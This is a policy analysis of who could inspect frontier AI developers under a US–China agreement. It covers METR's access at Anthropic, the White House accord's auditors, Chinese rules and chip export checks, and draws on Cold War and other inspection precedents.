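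METR isn't fully independent either. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it free use of their models, which it uses partly for its own research and engineering. NDTV also reports that experts are concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers. The same report doesn't name any evaluator that OpenAI has let in.

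Anthropic is developing three levels of access for outside evaluators. An evaluator at the lowest level investigates a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has this level of access and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. An evaluator at the middle level gets more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may black out passages and the evaluator may challenge this in public. METR is at the top level, with similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

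Anthropic is also arranging for Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, to test its models. Faculty is based in London and Accenture is incorporated in Ireland, so the partnership could bring foreign evaluators to Anthropic without an agreement between governments. The partnership is at an early stage, and the evaluators' citizenship isn't public. US deemed export rules could still apply to any foreign nationals among them.

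### What METR found and what it could publish

An earlier project shows how much a developer can withhold even after admitting an evaluator. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said the company gave METR test scores for unreleased models, estimates of their progress and interviews with researchers. He said this work was separate from the September pledge.

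METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speed-up probably came from AI itself. It also found that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published these findings even though some were unfavorable to Anthropic.

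Readers can't check how METR reached its conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, whereas the October arrangement allowed only "narrowly defined" redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information removed.

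McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The fear is reasonable, but the company had an obvious interest in deciding which details were dangerous, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The public can accept METR's conclusions if it trusts METR. The Chinese government, if asked to rely on them, would have to trust an American nonprofit that an American company had chosen, about evidence that the company had redacted. It would have more reason to trust the conclusions if one of its own experts had read the evidence in full, but that expert would then know what Anthropic was trying to keep from its competitors.

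Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident, and one that holds the secrets of several developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a digital key from it in March 2026 and used up a large amount of its credit for running public models. In May attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. It called both near-misses and spent more on security. It hasn't said who was responsible. Both attacks came before Anthropic gave METR's team employee-like access.

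### The auditors in the White House accord

Six companies signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Each promised to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its safety controls were operating as intended, according to the text quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. The clause sets no condition on the auditor's nationality or security clearance. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method.

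Each company can therefore set its own conditions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. A company might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its worst risks out of the audit. Desai is right about these omissions, though she runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications.

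On 3 December officials met the companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. The companies have until the end of December to hire external auditors, and each will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* does not name any auditors the companies have chosen. Anthropic may count METR as its external evaluator, since it announced METR's access in the same post that mentioned its signing of the accord.

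Under the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board. Foreign governments have no right to see the findings, and the quoted text doesn't require the company to send them to the US government either. But the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads the US task force that is following up the accord, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. If the United States later offered these audits to China as proof that it was keeping an agreement, China would notice that American companies had picked the auditors and that an intelligence chief was supervising the process. It would have similar doubts about a foreign audit firm, since the company under audit would be paying the firm.

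### China's regulators

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, give Chinese officials wide access to companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China. These companies must explain the sources, size and types of their training data, how they labelled the data and how their algorithms work. They must also give officials the technical help they need, and can't lawfully turn them away. The officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

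China's measures also cover foreign services offered to the Chinese public, so an American developer that entered the market would be subject to oversight by Chinese officials. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in mainland China, so this doesn't apply to them. The measures exclude research that a company doesn't offer to the public, much as the EU's AI Act largely excludes unreleased models.

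The measures don't give any outside evaluator the kind of continuing access that METR has at Anthropic. A foreign government can learn about a Chinese developer only from published papers, released weights and its own intelligence. China's regulators could check some of what an AI agreement might cover, but the United States would then have to rely on Chinese officials for the result.

### Checking on exported chips

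American officials have more access to foreign data centres than to foreign AI companies, because the US government controls the supply of the best chips. In 2024 the Commerce Department created a status that lets trusted data centres abroad receive controlled chips without a separate licence for each shipment. To get this status, an operator must accept on-site reviews by US officials, among other conditions.

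In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to two Gulf companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Because American law keeps export licences confidential, the public can't tell whether these requirements put US-approved monitors inside the data centres, what such monitors could see or whether they would have to be American.

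US officials also visit buyers abroad to check that exported goods are where they should be. The host government can refuse, but under a policy from October 2022, if it prevents a check for 60 days, the US can put the buyer on a list that makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, the US can move the buyer to a stricter list that may cut off supplies. American officials have carried out checks at Chinese companies under these rules, with the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation.

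The host here knowingly admits visitors who work for a foreign government because it wants the goods. The Gulf states need American chips more than the United States needs anything from their data centres, so they have little leverage to demand inspections in return. A two-way agreement with China would give each side something to lose by refusing inspections, but it would require the United States to admit Chinese officials on the same terms.

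| Arrangement | Who examines | What they can see | Citizenship or clearance condition | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | British officials | American models before release, and some details of their safeguards | British security clearance | The company |
| CAISI | US officials | Models that companies submit, and any model with published weights | US government hiring rules | The company, unless its weights are public |
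| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Commission staff or experts it appoints | Models on the EU market, including source code | None for appointed experts; nationality rules for the scientific panel | The company, at the risk of a fine or losing the EU market |
| METR at Anthropic | Six METR employees | Internal systems, but not architecture, customer data or privileged documents | None among the published requirements | Anthropic chooses the evaluator and can redact, but can't veto the findings |
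| White House accord | An auditor each company chooses | Whether safety controls work | None in the auditor clause | The company, since the accord is voluntary |
| China's generative AI measures | Chinese regulators | Training data and algorithms of public services | Chinese officials only | Nobody, if the service is public in China |
| US checks on exported chips | US officials | Chips, security and records at the buyer's site | US officials; terms for any other monitors aren't public | The buyer or its government, at the risk of losing supplies |

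## Can rival states inspect each other directly?

The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988, when each still had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other. Their inspectors counted and measured missiles. This is only a partial precedent for current AI proposals, which would have American and Chinese inspectors approve each other's training runs, question each other's researchers and, in one proposal, read a company's internal messages.

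### Thirty inspectors at a factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres within three years, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987). Each side could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, a small city near the Urals, and the Soviets to the Hercules plant in Magna, Utah.

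The Votkinsk plant had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still making the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The two looked much alike from the outside, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, so the American negotiators insisted on a permanent watch at the gate. The Soviets expected the Americans to drop the demand once they realised it would bring Soviet inspectors to American plants. "They thought we were just bluffing," a senior US official said in the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego Plant Apparently Included* (1987).

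The first full American team reached Votkinsk on 2 July 1988. It included army, navy, air force and marine officers, among them Scott Ritter, later of UNSCOM, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. They lived in a hotel at first, and Soviet escorts took them by bus to the plant, 15 kilometres away, where they had a compound of about two and a half acres. They could patrol the perimeter, install monitoring equipment, watch the exits and inspect certain railcars as they left, as the Federation of American Scientists records, but they had no right to tour the workshops.

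Under the treaty's inspection protocol, resident inspectors could travel up to 50 kilometres from the site for leisure if their escorts agreed. The host could examine their equipment at the border to check that it had no use beyond the inspection. In return, the inspectors had much the same immunity as diplomats for their persons, living quarters and papers. Soviet police couldn't arrest an American inspector for spying, so Moscow had to guard against espionage by limiting what inspectors could see.

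The two sides had equal inspection rights but used different equipment. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans at Votkinsk used 28 television cameras, while the Soviets at Magna used four. The Americans measured passing vehicles with an infrared scanner connected to a computer, and the Soviets used a long pole with black and white stripes.

### How each side guarded against spies

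The American government created an On-Site Inspection Agency that sent inspectors abroad and escorted Soviet inspectors in the United States. An FBI official served as its deputy director for counterintelligence. Before the first Soviet team arrived, the agency rehearsed an inspection at an American missile site, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Holds a Dry Run for Soviet Inspection of Missile Facilities*. In a rehearsal, the host can learn what visitors will be able to see from each corridor and move or cover it before they arrive.

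The Soviet Union admitted the Americans to a city that was closed to foreigners. Its defence ministry hired young women with language degrees to work at the monitoring site, according to The Moscow Times (2012). Some of the women became friends with the Americans, and some married them. Both the friendships and the marriages would have worried a counterintelligence officer, since a host government can put pressure on an inspector through a spouse's relatives. Neither government ended the inspections over espionage.

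How each side treated visiting inspectors also affected how its own inspectors were treated abroad. Soviet officials at Votkinsk often brought up the treatment of Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, and the American commanders flew there to see it for themselves. A petty restriction in one country could quickly lead to the same restriction in the other.

### The CargoScan dispute

To check compliance at Votkinsk, American inspectors had to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s by the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The missiles left the plant in closed railcars, so the Americans built CargoScan, a large X-ray machine that measured the second stage's length and diameter. Soviet negotiators had proposed letting inspectors use approved imaging devices.

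An X-ray of a missile can show more than its length. In February 1990, when the X-ray machine was almost ready, Soviet officials objected to how the Americans planned to store its magnetic tapes, to the procedures for operating it jointly and to its radiation safety rules, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The tapes probably worried them because American weapons designers could use a saved image to study the rest of the missile, while an inspector who only read the length off a screen would learn one number.

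The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each objection by citing the treaty and a memorandum that the two governments had signed in December 1989, but the Soviets did not accept his answers. In March a missile left the plant while the two sides were still arguing over whether the machine was ready, Lifflander (2015) recalled in The Moscow Times. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that US Secretary of State James Baker intervened personally, and that observers believed this was the highest-level complaint yet made under the treaty. The administration feared that conservative critics would use the episode against the arms treaties it hoped to sign that year.

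Delegations from both capitals flew to Votkinsk, and CargoScan eventually went into regular use. The argument reached a secretary of state even though the two countries had already agreed on the machine, the measurement and the pass mark. According to the Federation of American Scientists, such disputes went first to the people at the gate, then to the governments, and finally to a joint commission in Geneva. An AI agreement would need a similar process, and would probably need it more often.

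### New START's inspections and their end

New START, which entered into force in 2011, allowed each side 18 short inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at other sites. At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The treaty also limited the host's grounds for refusing an inspector it had already accepted.

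The US government counts 328 inspections by the two sides before the pandemic stopped travel in March 2020. Each side was allowed 18 a year, which comes to 324 for both over nine years, so they used almost every visit they were entitled to. The inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions.

New START inspections never resumed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In August 2022 Russia refused to restart them, complaining that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching American sites. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The complaint about travel may have been a pretext, but it shows how a reciprocal arrangement can end when one state can't send its own inspectors, or says it can't, and refuses to admit the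 other side's.

American monitoring at Votkinsk ended for a related reason. Inspectors stayed on under the 1991 START treaty until December 2009, but Russia had come to consider the arrangement one-sided, and New START did not renew it.

### Why the superpowers tolerated each other's inspectors

Reciprocity was one reason the United States and the Soviet Union could inspect each other directly, as both sides' conduct at Votkinsk and Magna shows. Another was that inspectors could count or measure what the treaties limited. Inspectors from either country should have got the same length when they measured a rocket stage, and knowing that length did not help them build a rocket.

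A third reason was rough parity in long-range weapons. Each country had enough of them to destroy the other, whatever an inspector found out at a factory gate. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, the watching state could therefore gain little by exploiting what it learned. There was no such parity in the missiles that the INF Treaty banned, of which the Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 and the United States 846, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

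The balance in AI is less stable. In a panel discussion reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In that position, the leader fears that inspectors will give away its lead, and the follower fears an agreement that makes the lead permanent.

The hosts had also limited in advance what inspectors could see by negotiating the equipment, the distances and the covers. Inspectors worked at bases and factory gates, not in the laboratories that designed the weapons. The closest the two sides came to sharing research data was under the 1991 treaty, which required each to share almost all the measurements its missiles transmitted during test flights. Those measurements described how a missile performed, but not how to design one.

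### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil have inspected each other's nuclear plants since the early 1990s through a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which sends inspectors from each country to the other's plants. Most of the inspectors work for nuclear institutions in their own countries, and ABACC calls on them for missions. The IAEA also inspects both countries under a four-party agreement signed in 1991, so other governments don't have to rely only on the two countries' inspections of each other.

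Brazil admitted inspectors without showing them its most sensitive technology. At its Resende enrichment plant, it put panels around the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, because it regarded their design as an industrial secret. In 2004 the IAEA pressed for a better view. After months of talks, the agency accepted an arrangement that kept the centrifuges hidden but let inspectors see more of the pipes and valves around them.

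Inspectors could still check the plant by weighing and sampling what went in and what came out. If 1,000 kilograms of uranium enter and only 990 come out as product and waste, they can ask about the other 10 without knowing how the centrifuge works. They also needed to see the pipes, because a different arrangement could let the operator enrich the uranium further than declared. The panels hid the centrifuge design from inspectors of every nationality, so Brazil did not need to reject inspectors to protect it.

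Argentina and Brazil were much easier partners than the United States and China would be. Neither had nuclear weapons, and their programmes were of comparable size. Both had recently returned to civilian rule, and their presidents had toured each other's enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, before ABACC existed. ABACC is good evidence that two neighbours who are already reconciling can share an inspectorate, but weaker evidence that two powers that each fear the other's dominance could do the same.

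### A draft AI agreement with inspectors from both sides

The most detailed draft of a US–China inspection system for AI is an appendix to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that believes superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would probably cause human extinction. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either country.

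| Task | Who does it | How the draft protects the host |
|---|---|---|
| Approving training runs between the two limits | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, either of whom can refuse | Inspectors can't take data or storage devices away |
| Watching how large chip clusters are used | Resident inspectors, cameras, sensors or devices on the chips, as the technical body decides | Sensitive sites can have more automated checks and less access for foreigners |
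| Verifying a ban on some research | American and Chinese interviewers, and auditors from both countries inside selected organisations | The researcher's own government may oversee the interview; reports leave out as much sensitive information as possible |
| Challenge inspections | A team that both the requesting and the inspected state have approved | At most 20 a year in each country; inspectors pass on only what is pertinent |

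The approval rule would keep inspectors busy. The 10,000-chip cluster described earlier performs about 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so a training run using all of it would pass the lower limit after about 42 minutes and the upper one in just under three days. A developer that runs experiments every day couldn't wait for inspectors to fly in, so they would have to live nearby, as they did at Votkinsk. The inspectors at Votkinsk examined finished products at the gate, whereas these inspectors would read the training code to check that it used only methods from an approved list.

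In a challenge inspection, the inspected state must open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call, and officials may search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. But the council can call an inspection only by consensus, which is a serious weakness because both the United States and China sit on it. If the United States suspected a hidden data centre in China, China could block the inspection before anyone discussed who would be on the team. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, a challenge inspection by contrast goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes to stop it within 12 hours.

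Even when both countries agreed to an inspection, the host would have a second veto over the individual inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of inspectors both sides had already approved, which should prevent a dispute over names once the 24 hours had begun. The draft doesn't set a minimum number of inspectors that a state must accept, so a host could approve very few.

The draft's rules on leaks are in tension. Inspectors on a challenge inspection must take "absolute care" with the host's secrets and report only what is pertinent. Yet the technical body must give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives or produces, unfiltered, and it can ask a developer for copies of a model during and after training. Read literally, those clauses would let each government obtain the weights of the other country's models without any inspector breaking a rule.

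Scher and colleagues leave the details of monitoring to later annexes, which could fix this leak. Their limits would also make it less harmful, because new models would stay below the scale of the most advanced systems of 2025. They included the sharing rule because they expect each government to insist on judging the evidence itself. The rule would help the state that relies on the inspections, but the host could no longer count on the inspectorate to keep anything from its rival.

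The research interviews would give intelligence services another opportunity. Officials of a rival government would meet a country's AI researchers, and the draft separately requires states to offer asylum or similar protection to people who report violations. An American interviewer in Beijing could therefore make a lawful offer of asylum that a Chinese security officer could not distinguish from an attempt to recruit a spy. The draft lets the researcher's own government oversee the interview, but a researcher who knows of a violation is unlikely to mention it in front of her government's officials.

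Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would risk leaking sensitive information and would give up the American lead in AI. They accept both because they think racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous. A government that considers extinction unlikely would have much less reason to do so.

### Opening the whole company

A proposal from August 2026 would give inspectors much wider access. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026), of the Center for AI Safety in the United States, think a slowdown need not wait for devices that can monitor chips without revealing secrets, because people could do the job now. Under their "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would have physical access to the other country's leading AI companies. They could also read, but not alter, company messages, work logs, code and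 records of how the chips were used.

Choussat and Khoja say that most of the necessary records already exist, because companies log their experiments and often record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could check whether the jobs that use the most computing power are forbidden research. They could also question staff, limit how long AI systems work without supervision, and test a model before and after further training to see how much it has improved. To find hidden projects, the two countries would audit the few companies that make advanced chips and compare their sales with the chips each side had declared.

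Inspectors with this much access would be hard to deceive about work inside the company, because a developer would have to keep a forbidden project out of its code, messages and computing records while dozens of people worked on it. The proposal therefore suits bans on research, which inspectors can't verify by counting chips.

Other plans also assume considerable openness. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, training would happen only in audited clusters, and research would be transparent. The paper's main condition is that each country can act in time if the other secretly advances, which favours having inspectors on site every day.

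Those inspectors don't have to work for the rival government. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which catalogues 28 ways to check a research ban, the inspectors work for a verification authority. Choussat and Khoja specify inspectors from the two rivals, so their proposal works only if a host is willing to let a rival's officials read its secrets.

### Can rivals already steal these secrets?

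Choussat and Khoja argue that the host would lose little from inspection, because AI companies' trade secrets are already easy for states to steal. Employees move between companies, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat systems. A government can bribe or coerce an insider, break into a network or plant spyware in hardware. If a country raced ahead, its secrets would soon leak to its rival anyway.

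Determined intelligence services probably do get some of this material, since even a single employee, Linwei Ding, took files from Google for months unnoticed. But thieves get fragments, and often can't tell whether a document is current or whether the project it describes succeeded. An inspector with access to the logs could see which experiments failed, ask the researchers why, and come back the next day for the latest results.

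Inspections would add little to what a rival already learns through theft only if the theft were almost complete and almost immediate. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a developer finds one useful training method a month, and its rival steals a third of them, each about nine months late. The rival lacks the nine newest methods and two-thirds of the older ones. If an inspector passed on every method within a week, the rival would be a week behind on all of them.

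The existing AI gap between the United States and China is some evidence that theft does not give China every American method immediately. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China got all American methods at once, the remaining gap would have to come from other things, mainly chips. Chips may explain part of the gap, since US export controls limit China's supply, but nobody has measured how much each factor contributes.

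The two countries would also have unequal amounts to lose, whereas at Votkinsk and Magna each side gave up roughly the same kind of information. American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while China promotes cheaper open-source models, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). A Chinese developer that has already published its weights would reveal less by admitting inspectors than an American one that has published nothing. China might instead fear that inspectors would find out how many chips it had obtained, and from whom.

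Under whole-lab inspection, each country would also have to give the other's officials more access to its labs than it requires for independent evaluators at home. Anthropic does not show its models' architecture to the METR staff who work in its offices, but an inspector who could read the code would see it. China's rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

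A better defence would be that the secrets lose much of their value during a slowdown, because a rival can't do much with a stolen method if inspectors can stop it from running large experiments. But the rival would still know the method if the agreement collapsed, and that knowledge might lead it to leave the agreement sooner. Learning the length of a rocket stage gave an INF inspector's country no comparable advantage.

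### Counting warheads and reading logs

Choussat and Khoja end with the Cold War precedent, arguing that if inspectors could count warheads in Siberia and North Dakota, they can check work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. Two hostile governments admitted each other's officers to military bases for years, so nationality alone need not make inspection impossible. But the precedent is weaker support for checking work logs, because the officers only had to report a count, using a method both governments had already agreed on.

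Inspectors can rarely judge compliance so easily from a research log. Whole-lab inspection would allow some training that makes a model safer and restrict training that makes it more capable. Suppose a log shows an experiment that made a model better at finding faults in its own reasoning. The developer might call this safety work, a rival's inspector might call it a step towards AI that improves itself, and both could be right. The governments would need a way to settle such disputes within days, and each ruling would require showing more of the research to more people.

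Inspectors may also need help searching the large volume of company records. Choussat and Khoja suggest that they use AI systems, either the company's own or outside ones that the inspectors trust. If they use the company's system, they have to trust a tool built by the company they are inspecting. If they bring their own, the host has to let a rival's software read everything the company has written, and that software could detect and retain far more than a person could. CargoScan's tapes caused a crisis even though they held much less information, only pictures of one missile at a time.

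Inspectors with access only to companies would also miss research that a government moved into a classified laboratory. Choussat and Khoja answer that the project would still need chips, which the two countries could trace through suppliers. They add that a state could respond to a refusal with export controls or sabotage. Tracing works best while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips. It becomes less reliable as China builds its own chip industry, and it wouldn't detect a small team working on better methods with ordinary hardware.

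No detailed published rebuttal of whole-lab inspection is known, but American officials have rejected its premise. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that, unlike with the Soviet Union, the United States could not verify whether China was keeping a promise about AI: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". The Associated Press report gives no technical reason, and Sacks was arguing against a slowdown. Whole-lab inspection is a serious answer to his objection for work inside a known company, because an inspector with full access could verify a great deal. But Washington would have to give Chinese officials the same access to American companies.

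## Can inspectors from neutral countries do the job?

Washington and Beijing could avoid admitting each other's officials by asking other countries to supply the inspectors. The two sides in the Korean War wrote a similar idea into their 1953 armistice, and the nuclear powers argued over one for years in the test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963. Neither attempt led to inspections that both sides trusted.

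### Who would run the test-ban stations?

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both Cold War blocs agreed in Geneva that about 170 monitoring stations could detect most nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) notes that the scientists' report did not make clear who would staff the stations. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so a great deal would depend on the people who ran the instruments.

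The Soviet Union wanted each host country to run the stations on its own territory. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram Supnu 121 From Geneva* gives the text of the Soviet proposal from December 1958. A station would have up to 30 specialists, all citizens of the host country except for one or two "controllers" from each side, so a station in Siberia would have had at most two Western staff. The controllers would seal the recording instruments, watch whenever anyone removed the records, and supervise how the staff used the equipment. A citizen of the host country would be in charge, and the other side's chief controller could add a dissenting opinion to the station's reports.

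Western scientists thought a host could easily cheat such a system. At the time, the only accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move upwards at every distant station, whereas an earthquake should make it move downwards first at some of them. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, report the Western objection that, at most stations, someone could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires, which would let a host make its own bomb look like an earthquake.

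The United States and Britain wanted international staff instead. For stations in countries without nuclear weapons, they proposed a staff that was one-third American or British, one-third Soviet and one-third neutral, according to The Press' *Deadlock at Geneva* (1959). The Soviet delegates said they would not trust such a team even in India, Sweden or Mexico. They asked how Moscow could be sure that international staff wouldn't falsely accuse it, or cover up for the Americans and British. A British minister told Parliament that month that the Soviet plan would exclude all neutral nationals from the stations, according to Hansard (1959).

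The Soviet Union feared that neutral inspectors would side with the West. Under the Western plan, a station with 30 staff would have ten from the Soviet Union, ten from the United States and Britain, and ten from neutral countries. If the neutral staff leaned towards the West, they and the Western staff would outnumber the Soviet staff two to one. Khrushchev told the American columnist Walter Lippmann in 1961 that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. That year his negotiators also demanded that a Soviet, a Western and a neutral official run the control organisation jointly, instead of a single neutral administrator.

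### How far staffing contributed to the failure

The dispute over staffing helped deadlock the talks in early 1959, but it soon became one of the easier ones. In April the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, advised Washington to accept a limited number of host-country staff at each station. In *Telegram Supnu 382 From Geneva*, he explained that the Soviets had dropped their idea of controllers and now agreed that the technical staff did the real work of control. He wanted staffing settled so that it would not seem as important as on-site inspection and the Soviet demand for a veto.

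The West later moved much further toward the Soviet position. Time described an earlier Western plan with international teams at 180 stations, 19 of them in the Soviet Union, and at least 12 on-site inspections there each year. The Soviets replied that only a country's own nationals could inspect it. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a treaty under which countries would own and staff most of the stations themselves. A commission of four Western, four Eastern and seven non-aligned states would set equipment standards and run some additional stations.

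The non-aligned states at the talks then suggested that the whole commission decide which suspicious events to inspect. The Western governments refused, according to Richards and Zavales. They would let neutral countries set technical standards, but not decide whether an inspection should take place. An AI agreement could face the same objection. The United States might let a Swiss engineer calibrate power meters in a Chinese data centre, yet refuse to let a majority of neutral states reject its request for a search.

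By early 1963 the main dispute was whether to allow three or seven on-site inspections a year. The United States had come down from 20 to seven, and Burr and Montford write that President Kennedy would have considered six or even five if the two sides agreed on how inspections would work.

That condition included who would carry out the inspections. An American negotiator raised the composition of inspection teams, among other subjects, in January 1963, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. The American delegate Charles Stelle later told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the offer of seven inspections was tied to certain arrangements for carrying them out, as a United Nations record shows. The two governments never settled these arrangements. In Moscow that July, Khrushchev withdrew even his offer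 of two or three inspections, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, and the treaty did not cover underground tests.

A better rule for staffing the inspections probably wouldn't have saved the wider ban. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, and inspectors from a neutral country such as Sweden could have discovered that as easily as Americans. Kennedy also faced senators and generals who might have rejected any treaty that allowed only a few inspections.

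The American demand for inspectors also rested partly on a mistake. In 1959 a US Air Force seismologist told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, according to Richards and Zavales, scientists knew the true number was close to zero. Governments negotiating over AI inspectors could make the negotiations easier by first finding out how many cases remote monitoring would leave unresolved.

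### Korea's neutral commission

The Korean armistice barred both sides from bringing in extra troops or weapons. They could replace a worn-out tank with one of the same type and rotate up to 35,000 troops a month. A Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission was to check compliance at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, and to send mobile teams wherever someone reported a violation.

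*The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) explains that the Korean War armistice counted any country as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea. The American-led UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland. North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, both Soviet satellites. Each pair supplied half the officers on every inspection team, and nobody had a tie-breaking vote.

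In the North, the teams could inspect only with two hours' notice, and they could not see original documents. They examined about four trains a week at one railway station, and the contents always matched the North Korean declaration. Meanwhile, according to James Lee, a former adviser to the UN Command, North Korea brought in aircraft and weapons through places where the commission had no inspectors. Sven Grafström, the head of the Swedish delegation, thought that effective control would take at least a hundred inspection sites on each side.

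An inspection in October 1953 shows how the even split worked. The UN Command had intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in jet fighters, packed in containers, after the armistice, and asked for a mobile team to visit Uiju airfield. The Polish and Czechoslovak members refused to send one, then disputed the wording of the request. When the team finally arrived, it found no containers. A Swiss member asked for the airfield's flight records to see whether the planes there had arrived before or after the armistice, but the base commander refused. The Czechoslovak members wanted to report that the planes had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign, so the commission sent no report.

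The Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors could still travel to the South's ports, and American officials accused them of espionage. Lee makes the same accusation, though he worked for one of the parties. The inspectors may not have needed to break any rules, since Time's *The Mess in Korea* reported that they were gathering useful information legally by looking around docks and airfields. The Korea Times (2013) reports that Czechoslovakia's defence ministry had prepared its personnel for Korea from 1952 in a secret army unit codenamed "9999". This is strange preparation for neutral observers, but it doesn't prove that they spied.

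The UN Command also restricted inspections. Jonsson found that from April 1954 the teams in the South could no longer see original documents and had to apply before checking troop rotations, although Time wrote in 1956 that the inspectors "freely ranged South Korea". South Korea's police chief told the Poles and Czechoslovaks that he couldn't guarantee their safety.

Sweden and Switzerland agreed with the Americans that the commission was not working, but they refused to walk out under American pressure because that could harm their relations with China and the Soviet Union. Although they were more neutral than Poland and Czechoslovakia, they also had to consider how powerful governments would react. A Swiss or Singaporean official who had to report an American or Chinese violation of an AI agreement would be in much the same position.

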